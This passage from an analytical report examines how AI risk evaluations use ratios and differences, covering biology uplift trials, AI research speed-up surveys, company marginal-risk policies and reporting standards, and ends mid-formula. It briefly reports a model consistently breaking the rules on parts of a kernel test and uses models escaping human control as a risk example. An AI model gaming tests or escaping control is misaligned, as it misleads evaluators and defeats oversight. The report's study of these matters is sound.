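The results conflict on both the absolute and relative scales. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about 12 percentage points, above the laboratory trial's upper limit of 7. With the baseline held at 5%, their interval corresponds to risk ratios of 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlap the laboratory trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Novices may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both explanations are plausible, but the lack of hands-on skills in written tests does not fully explain the difference in ratios. If a model improves only people's knowledge, and poor technique spoils the same proportion of attempts in both groups, the risk difference shrinks but the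 ratio should stay at 3.4.

The laboratory trial makes a ratio that high unlikely, so the written tests must overstate how much models improved the knowledge people needed in the laboratory. One possible reason is that control participants in the computer study had an hour and a half for most questions, while those in the laboratory had eight weeks to search, watch videos and learn from failed attempts. Another possible reason is the all-or-nothing marking, which can turn a modest gain in knowledge into a large ratio. Neither study can separate these explanations, and evaluators should not rely on the written tests to multiply a real-world success rate by 4.16 or 3.4.

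### Two earlier pilots

Before the large trial, two much smaller ones had tried to measure uplift in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people fairly basic procedures to carry out, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. If everyone in both groups succeeds, the risk ratio is 1 and the risk difference is 0, however good the model is. Anthropic concluded that hands-on know-how might be less of a barrier than many people had suggested, and agreed to co-sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum later helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which more than half of the control group managed cell culture but very few completed the harder tasks.

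*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the second pilot, which involved ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. They had two attempts to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes three days. An expert helped those who got stuck.

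The published results for each person allow several definitions of success. For example, two participants finished all three days without producing the protein.

| Definition of success | Internet only | With the model | Difference, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Protein confirmed, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 | 2 |
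| Protein confirmed, within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 1.5 |

The ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3 depending on the definition, while the difference is 20 points under every definition but the first. That consistency means little because each group had only five people, so 20 points is one person. Even the gap on the first attempt could easily be luck. If the same four people would have finished with or without the model, random assignment would put at least three of them in the model's group 26% of the time.

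Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to test for an effect and that their task was too easy. They argue that very few people, or none, should be able to complete a good test task without AI. Because three of the five control participants finished, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's could not have exceeded 1.7. But a harder task creates the opposite problem, as it did in the larger trial. When almost nobody in the control group succeeds, the difference between the two rates is still meaningful, but each additional success changes the ratio greatly.

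### The UK institute's multiples

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also compared novices and experts with AI, and most of the comparisons in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) are relative. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Those with models had "significantly higher odds" of writing a feasible protocol, by a factor of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The passage doesn't give either group's success rate, and very different rates could produce the same odds ratio.

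| Feasible protocols without a model | With a model | Risk ratio | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 15 |

AISI's wording is correct because it refers to odds. Transformer was less careful in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which reported that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol. That would be roughly true if almost nobody succeeded without a model, but impossible if more than 21% of the control group had succeeded.

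Transformer also reports AISI's finding that novices with access to a language model can complete difficult laboratory work. Without a comparison group, this absolute claim doesn't establish uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five novices completed the core sequence with only the internet.

AISI reports that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended questions by "up to 60%". Other figures in the report show that this means 60% of the experts' score rather than 60 percentage points. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, and the report puts models in 2022 at −0.4 relative to them. If that meant 40 percentage points, the models' score would have been negative, so the scale must be proportional. Models therefore rose from about 23% to about 61%, which is 23 points above the experts.

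The report's summary also says that models are "up to 90% better" than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, but gives neither score. If the test has a maximum score, the experts scored no more than 53% of it. Elsewhere AISI reports absolute levels, such as a rise from 5% to 60% in models' success rate on self-replication tests.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think that trials with novices test the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from an improving model earlier than novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete dangerous work, the same model may have been helping people with partial expertise for years. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence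 researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs, there would be about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If every success did the same damage, a model that raised each novice's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would add as much expected harm as one that raised each expert's chance by 1.5 percentage points.

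Ratios would be a poor guide to this comparison. If the novices started with a one-in-a-million chance and the experts at 10%, the novices' gain would be an elevenfold increase and the experts' a relative increase of only 15%, even though the expected harm would be the same. A company that used one ratio as the threshold for both groups would react to the novices' gain and ignore the experts'.

The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause mass deaths, to try, or to do great damage if they succeed. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and historical cases give some reason to think that trained people make a disproportionate share of serious attempts. Expert uplift is the better early warning, but novice uplift may matter more for the total harm once a model is good enough to help anyone.

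There is little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. Specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview had the impression that it helped most where the user knew least. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists, the group that critics consider most dangerous, so neither the relative nor the absolute effect of AI on their practical success is known.

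## Speed-up multiples in evaluations of AI research ability

AI companies can closely study one group of experts, their own researchers. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two reasons for testing how much of the work of AI research its models can do. Models that did much of this work could speed up progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer kept up. The ability would also be an early sign that models can do research in other fields and act with little supervision.

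The results usually come as multiples because the tests don't share a unit. One measures how fast a program runs, another how productive people feel, and a third how quickly benchmark scores rise, so a result of "2x" means something different in each.

### The kernel task

A kernel is a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip, and companies run them an enormous number of times when they train a model. In Anthropic's test, a model has to make a kernel faster, and the score is the original running time divided by the new one. The model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. The best result for Opus 4.6 was 190x with the standard scaffold and 427x with an experimental one. The table converts these multiples to running times for a kernel that originally took 1,000 seconds, and adds Anthropic's estimates of how long an expert would need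 to match some of the speed-ups.

| Speed-up | Running time, seconds | Expert work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – |
| 4x | 250 | about 1 hour |
| 190x (standard scaffold) | 5.3 | – |
| 200x | 5.0 | about 8 hours |
| 300x | 3.3 | about 40 hours |
| 427x (experimental scaffold) | 2.3 | beyond the scale |

Going from 190x to 427x saves 2.9 seconds, or 0.3% of the original running time, while the expert's first hour saves 750 seconds. Measured by time saved, 427x is hardly better than 190x, but on Anthropic's scale 190x corresponds to slightly less than a day of expert work and 427x to more than a week.

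The ratio is the better measure here of both skill and time saved. Nobody would train a model with the original slow kernel, so its running time is the wrong baseline for measuring the time saved. A company that already had the 190x version would cut its running time by more than half by switching to the faster version, and could do 2.2 times as much of that calculation on the same chips.

The speed-up multiple is an uneven measure of skill. An expert needs about seven more hours to get from 4x to 200x, a fiftyfold improvement, and another 32 hours to get from 200x to 300x. Most readers who saw only the multiples would guess that the first step was harder.

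Both published figures are also best results. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the maximum, though the mean on this task also exceeded the 100x threshold. Because the same model produced both figures, the gap between them shows how much more it could do with better tools. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, but did not think such problems changed its overall conclusion.

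Later models using the standard scaffold scored above the top of the scale. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports speed-ups of 372x for Claude Opus 4.7, 431x for Claude Mythos 5 and 449x for Opus 5.

The July card also shows how much a multiple depends on the starting point. In another task, models speed up the code that trains a small language model. Opus 5 made the original code 69x faster and Mythos 5 made it 70x faster. In a harder version that starts from code an expert has already optimized, their speed-ups were 14x and 8x. That starting code may be the expert solution from the earlier version, which was 4x faster than the original. If so, Opus 5's final code was 57x faster than the original, and the new baseline explains most of the drop in its multiple, but Mythos 5's final code was only 33x faster. The prompt also changed, which may have affected the two models differently.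 Anthropic equates 4x with 4–8 hours of human work in both versions, although a fourfold gain is presumably harder to find in code that an expert has already improved.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x). The mean was 152% (about 2.5x) and the median was 100% (2x).

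One high estimate can raise a mean like this a lot. If only one person gave the 700% estimate, the mean of the other 15 was 115%.

Even if every answer was accurate, the mean may not be the group's speed-up. Suppose that AI makes one person 1.3x as fast and another 8x. The mean is 4.65x, which is correct if the two would produce equal amounts without AI and their output adds up. But suppose each has a 40-hour part of a project, and the second can't start until the first has finished. The project then takes 36 hours instead of 80, a speed-up of only 2.2x, because the person AI helps less takes most of those 36 hours.

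The survey for Claude Opus 4.5, three months earlier, had a threshold. Anthropic would consider the result reassuring if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below 3x. Among the heavy users surveyed, the median was 2x and the mean was over 3x, so the model passed but would have failed if the threshold had applied to the mean. A majority rule prevents a single extreme answer from changing the result, but it would also be satisfied if nearly half the staff reported 10x. The February survey covered a wider range of staff and had no fixed threshold.

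Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had either meant an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who had said no, so the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers.

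The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published the same month and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge their productivity with AI.

### Felt and measured speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would believe they had saved 24 minutes when they had lost about 23. In multiples, they believed they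 worked 1.25x as fast with AI, but they actually worked at 0.84x their normal speed.

That result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their code thoroughly. METR ran a second experiment later that year. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

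Self-reported speed-ups have since risen much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4x, this time as a geometric mean, which gives high answers less weight. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than 2x as fast. In comments included in Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that the 4x was too high. But the staff's figure could be right even if overall progress was less than 2x as fast.

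### From one task to a whole project

If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a task gets faster. If the part that took 20% of the time becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 80% + 2% = 82% of the original time, making it 1.22x as fast overall.

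| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that part is 10x faster | Whole project, if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |

If the kernel originally accounted for 20% of a program's running time, a 190x kernel speed-up makes the whole program 1.248x as fast, and a 427x speed-up makes it 1.249x as fast. Going from 190x to 427x matters only if the kernel still takes up much of the running time after the 190x speed-up.

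The table shows shares of working time before AI. After a tenfold speed-up, work that used to take 20% of the time takes about 2.4% of the new, shorter total. A company that asked its staff how they spend their days now would therefore greatly underestimate how much of the original work AI had sped up. The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, but researchers who can write code faster may run more experiments.

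The largest multiples probably come from the parts of research that are easiest to speed up. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with clear scores and plentiful feedback, but below expert level at the judgement needed when feedback is sparse or expensive. It saw a similar pattern in the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) calls it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research.

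### The 2x threshold

According to the September card, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic has an absolute test for this, in which a model diagnoses engineering problems that the company's staff once solved. A model able to replace the staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress because of AI.

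This 2x is much harder to reach than the 3x in the earlier survey because it refers to the whole company's progress rather than one person's productivity. Cotra (2026) works out how the two are related in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic improvement. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary labour speed-up at 4x to 9x.

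The next table applies the same assumptions to the figures above. The lower value in each range is the result if algorithms previously provided half of all progress, and the higher value is the result if they provided two thirds.

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2x (median, February survey) | 1.2–1.3x |
| 3x (limit in the Opus 4.5 survey) | 1.4–1.5x |
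| 4x (average, April survey) | 1.5–1.7x |
| 9x | 2.0–2.3x |

A 4x speed-up for staff is therefore compatible with Anthropic's estimate of less than 2x for the company. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace might now take a speed-up of about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, because self-reports in METR's first trial were far from measured speed.

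### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure the acceleration. The public evidence is mostly an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on this index, and Mythos 5.1 scores 162. The ratio of these scores, 1.25, doesn't measure relative capability, because the 130 is as arbitrary as the lowest score of 1 in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. But a multiple can reasonably describe the pace of progress, because changing the starting number doesn't affect the ratio of two growth rates. This requires a point to represent the same gain in capability at the top of the index as lower down.

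Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when models from other companies are included. The 1.4x figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

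The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's cards had recently implied at least 1.5x and then about 1.7x, and that adding unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9x. In September, with data from fewer models, Anthropic had interpreted the same index as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the earlier rate.

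Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Whether 1.9x meets the threshold depends partly on the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Cotra's summary, however, Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research as its baseline. If progress was uneven in those years, that pace would be higher than METR's 19-month average, and the multiple would be lower.

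Whether Anthropic has met the threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration must be due to AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7x. If AI alone had to double the pace, the total would need to reach 2.25x. But Cotra summarizes the policy as requiring only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

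Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators, coincidentally the same ratio that put Opus 4.5 just under a 2x limit in the virology trial. The public statement was accurate in August, but it would also have been accurate if the speed-up had been only 1.1x. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

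The multiple alone can't show whether safety work will keep up, and that question was Anthropic's first reason for measuring acceleration. Suppose testing a new model takes two months. If major improvements used to arrive every twelve months, doubling the pace leaves six months between them, which is enough time. If they used to arrive every three months, the same doubling leaves six weeks, so the next model arrives before testing on the last one is finished.

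## Company policies that measure risk against other AI models

The 2x threshold compares Anthropic's pace of progress with its own past pace. Several companies also compare a new model's risk with that of models their competitors have released, and some reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. These comparisons use marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. A company could in principle state this difference in absolute units such as expected deaths, but policy writers contrast it with "absolute risk", by which they mean the total. The marginal risk of one more model can be close to zero when the total is very high.

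### Baselines before and after modern AI

The idea gained support in the 2024 debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging these models by the risk they add beyond existing technology such as the internet. They found that research at the time was not sufficient to assess this added risk for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

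Capable AI models are now part of existing technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, therefore separates two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

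The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a dangerous task with only the internet, 20% succeed with the best existing model, and 22% succeed with a new model. Compared with the internet alone (the pre-AI baseline), the new model adds 17 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4.4. This measures how much AI has changed the danger. Compared with the best existing model (the post-AI baseline), it adds 2 points, a ratio of 1.1, which is the change that one more release would make.

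The internet-only control groups in the uplift trials are a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses one in CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. To judge whether a model replaces scarce specialists, Anthropic compares it with a baseline that does not change as models improve, such as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

### How small increases accumulate

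The main concern in the ICML paper is that, with a post-AI baseline, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if the annual risk of some catastrophe starts at 1% and each of ten releases raises it to 1.1 times its previous level, it ends at about 2.6%.

| Release | Annual risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
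|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

The total ends at about 2.6 times its starting level. A rule against raising the risk by more than 50% would never block a release if the baseline moved with each release, but would block the fifth if the baseline stayed at 1%. If five companies each released two models a year, all ten releases could happen within twelve months.

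Stating the limit in absolute units doesn't stop small increases in risk from accumulating. If the rule let each release add at most 0.1 percentage points, ten releases could still double the risk from 1% to 2%. This can happen under relative and absolute limits alike because the baseline moves.

A rule that allows no increase in risk would prevent risk from accumulating. European transport regulators use such a rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But GAMAB's reference point is an accepted system, whereas an AI company using a post-AI baseline compares its model with the riskiest one available.

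The 10% in this example is invented, and nobody has measured how much real releases add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of the same "boiling frog" effect, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Both cite the earlier work on baselines for this warning, so they show that the concern has spread but are not independent evidence for it.

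### What the policies allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The table uses the wording collected for the brief in October 2025, except for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy.

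| Company and version | What the company compares | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor's highly capable system that lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe scenario would occur without "this particular model" | The critical threshold applies only if it would not |
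| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | It considers the added capability when rating a model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Its thresholds concern "material" uplift beyond these |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether competitors are close behind and have strong safety measures | It promises to delay a model only in certain cases |

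OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The clause may not last. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, where it rated its model Astra as having critical hacking capabilities.

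Google DeepMind has made its policy slightly less dependent on what other organisations do. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept a statement that its security recommendations have limited social value unless the whole field applies them.

Meta's test has a logical weakness. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is "uniquely enabling" because either one alone could enable the catastrophe, even though it could not happen if neither had been released. It is unclear whether Amazon's "existing tools" include other companies' models. If they do, Amazon's baseline rises with every release, and if they don't, it is close to a pre-AI baseline.

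### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline it used to measure risk, on the grounds that a catastrophic risk from another company's model does not make the same risk from Anthropic's acceptable. The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next safety level.

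In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little risk. Since the exception covers developers that are only about to pass a threshold, the baseline can be a forecast about a competitor.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

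The current text contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
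- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. For such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described the change as narrowing the conditions under which the company would delay a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026.

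The rewrite also requires more disclosure. Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its protections, and acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Readers should therefore get figures for both absolute and marginal risk, or at least descriptions of them, in more detail than the 2024 clause guaranteed.

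These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. If a highly capable model is imminent, what Anthropic knows about its competitors determines whether it has promised to delay that model.

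On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy permits such a pause whatever competitors do, but requires one only in the two cases above.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on a post-AI baseline when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Once people can download a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI therefore did this retraining itself before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

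OpenAI found that the retrained model did worse than its own o3 model, which it had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with other companies' open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained version without such retraining.

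The first comparison carries more weight because it places the model below a threshold that does not depend on what competitors have released. The second supports the release only if a slight increase is acceptable, and slight increases can accumulate. A company such as Microsoft, which counts open-weight models in its baseline, can now include gpt-oss, so the next model will appear to add risk only if it is riskier than gpt-oss.

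### The case for comparing models

Supporters of relative assessment can point out that comparing two models on the same tests is much easier than estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Because the correct outcomes are often unknown or expensive to establish for either system, it proposes assessing the new system relative to the old one.

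Comparison with other models can also be the right basis for a decision. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a company's model for an attack, and a competitor offers an equally capable model without safeguards. If 90 of the 100 would switch to the competitor's model, the company's safeguards prevent only 10 attempts. The safeguards also cost money and block some legitimate work. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced with Astra added about 20% in computing overhead. A company might reasonably spend that money on something that reduces the risk more.

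In the expected-harm formula, p₀ already includes the competitor's model, so releasing an equally capable model adds no expected harm if the number of attempts stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise considers safety frameworks most valuable for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

### Why the total can still rise

The argument works only if people planning attacks would switch to the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about that model or may find it hard to run, especially if it is open-weight and they would otherwise use a familiar chatbot. If only 40 of the 100 would switch, the safeguards prevent 60 attempts, and removing those safeguards is a serious step even though the two models have identical capabilities.

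Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. One company's model raises the chance for the first step to 90%, and another company's model does the same for the second step. The chance of completing both steps is 25% with neither model, 45% with either one alone, and 81% with both. If the first model is already available, releasing the second adds 36 percentage points, more than the 20 that the first added. Yet the second company might argue that its model is no more dangerous than the first, since each alone gives 45%.

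The risk of an accident with one company's model mostly adds to the risk from another's. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, nearly all of its own 1% risk, so the first model's existence doesn't justify that risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, makes the same objection using the example of laboratories that study dangerous viruses, each of which could start a pandemic through poor security.

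A reply to that post argues that one developer's contribution can be small. In its example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them make a catastrophe 96% likely and all three make it 99.2% likely, so the third adds only 3.2 points because the risk from the other two is already so high. The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor defence of marginal risk as a rule for every developer. Each of the three could say that it adds only 3.2 points, yet if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 99.2 points.

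Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the disease, but some legal systems would still hold each of them liable.

A company must also judge correctly that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Even with full access to Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and it has far less information about other companies' models. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of competitors grows. If a company assesses five rivals, with an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be both dangerous and poorly protected, it has a 41% chance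 of finding at least one false reason to relax its safeguards.

One company's policy can affect the safeguards at others. Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that other companies, which measure their models' risk against models including Meta's, could then weaken their own safeguards.

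OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose three companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 50%. The second could drop to 55% and the third to 60%, and each would still be more protective than the company it compared itself with. The third company would then answer 40% of dangerous requests, up from 5%. OpenAI's separate condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, ought to prevent this, but only if the company counts the effect of how everyone else responds to its decision.

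Regulation does not yet settle which comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their own model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether they may do the same when deciding which dangerous requests a model should refuse.

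## Proposed reporting standards for capability evaluations

Whatever baseline a company chooses, outsiders can check its comparison only if it publishes the underlying numbers. Since August 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for reports on dangerous capabilities. These standards can be usefully judged by whether a report that follows them gives readers enough data to calculate both the ratio and the difference, along with the uncertainty in each.

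The calculation needs two average scores and their 95% confidence intervals. Let s₀ be the baseline average and s₁ the average to compare with it, and suppose their intervals extend h₀ and h₁ on either side. If the averages are independent, the interval for the difference is approximately

(s₁ − s₀) ± √(h₀² + h₁²).

The interval for the ratio runs from (s₁/s₀) / k to (s₁/s₀) × k, where

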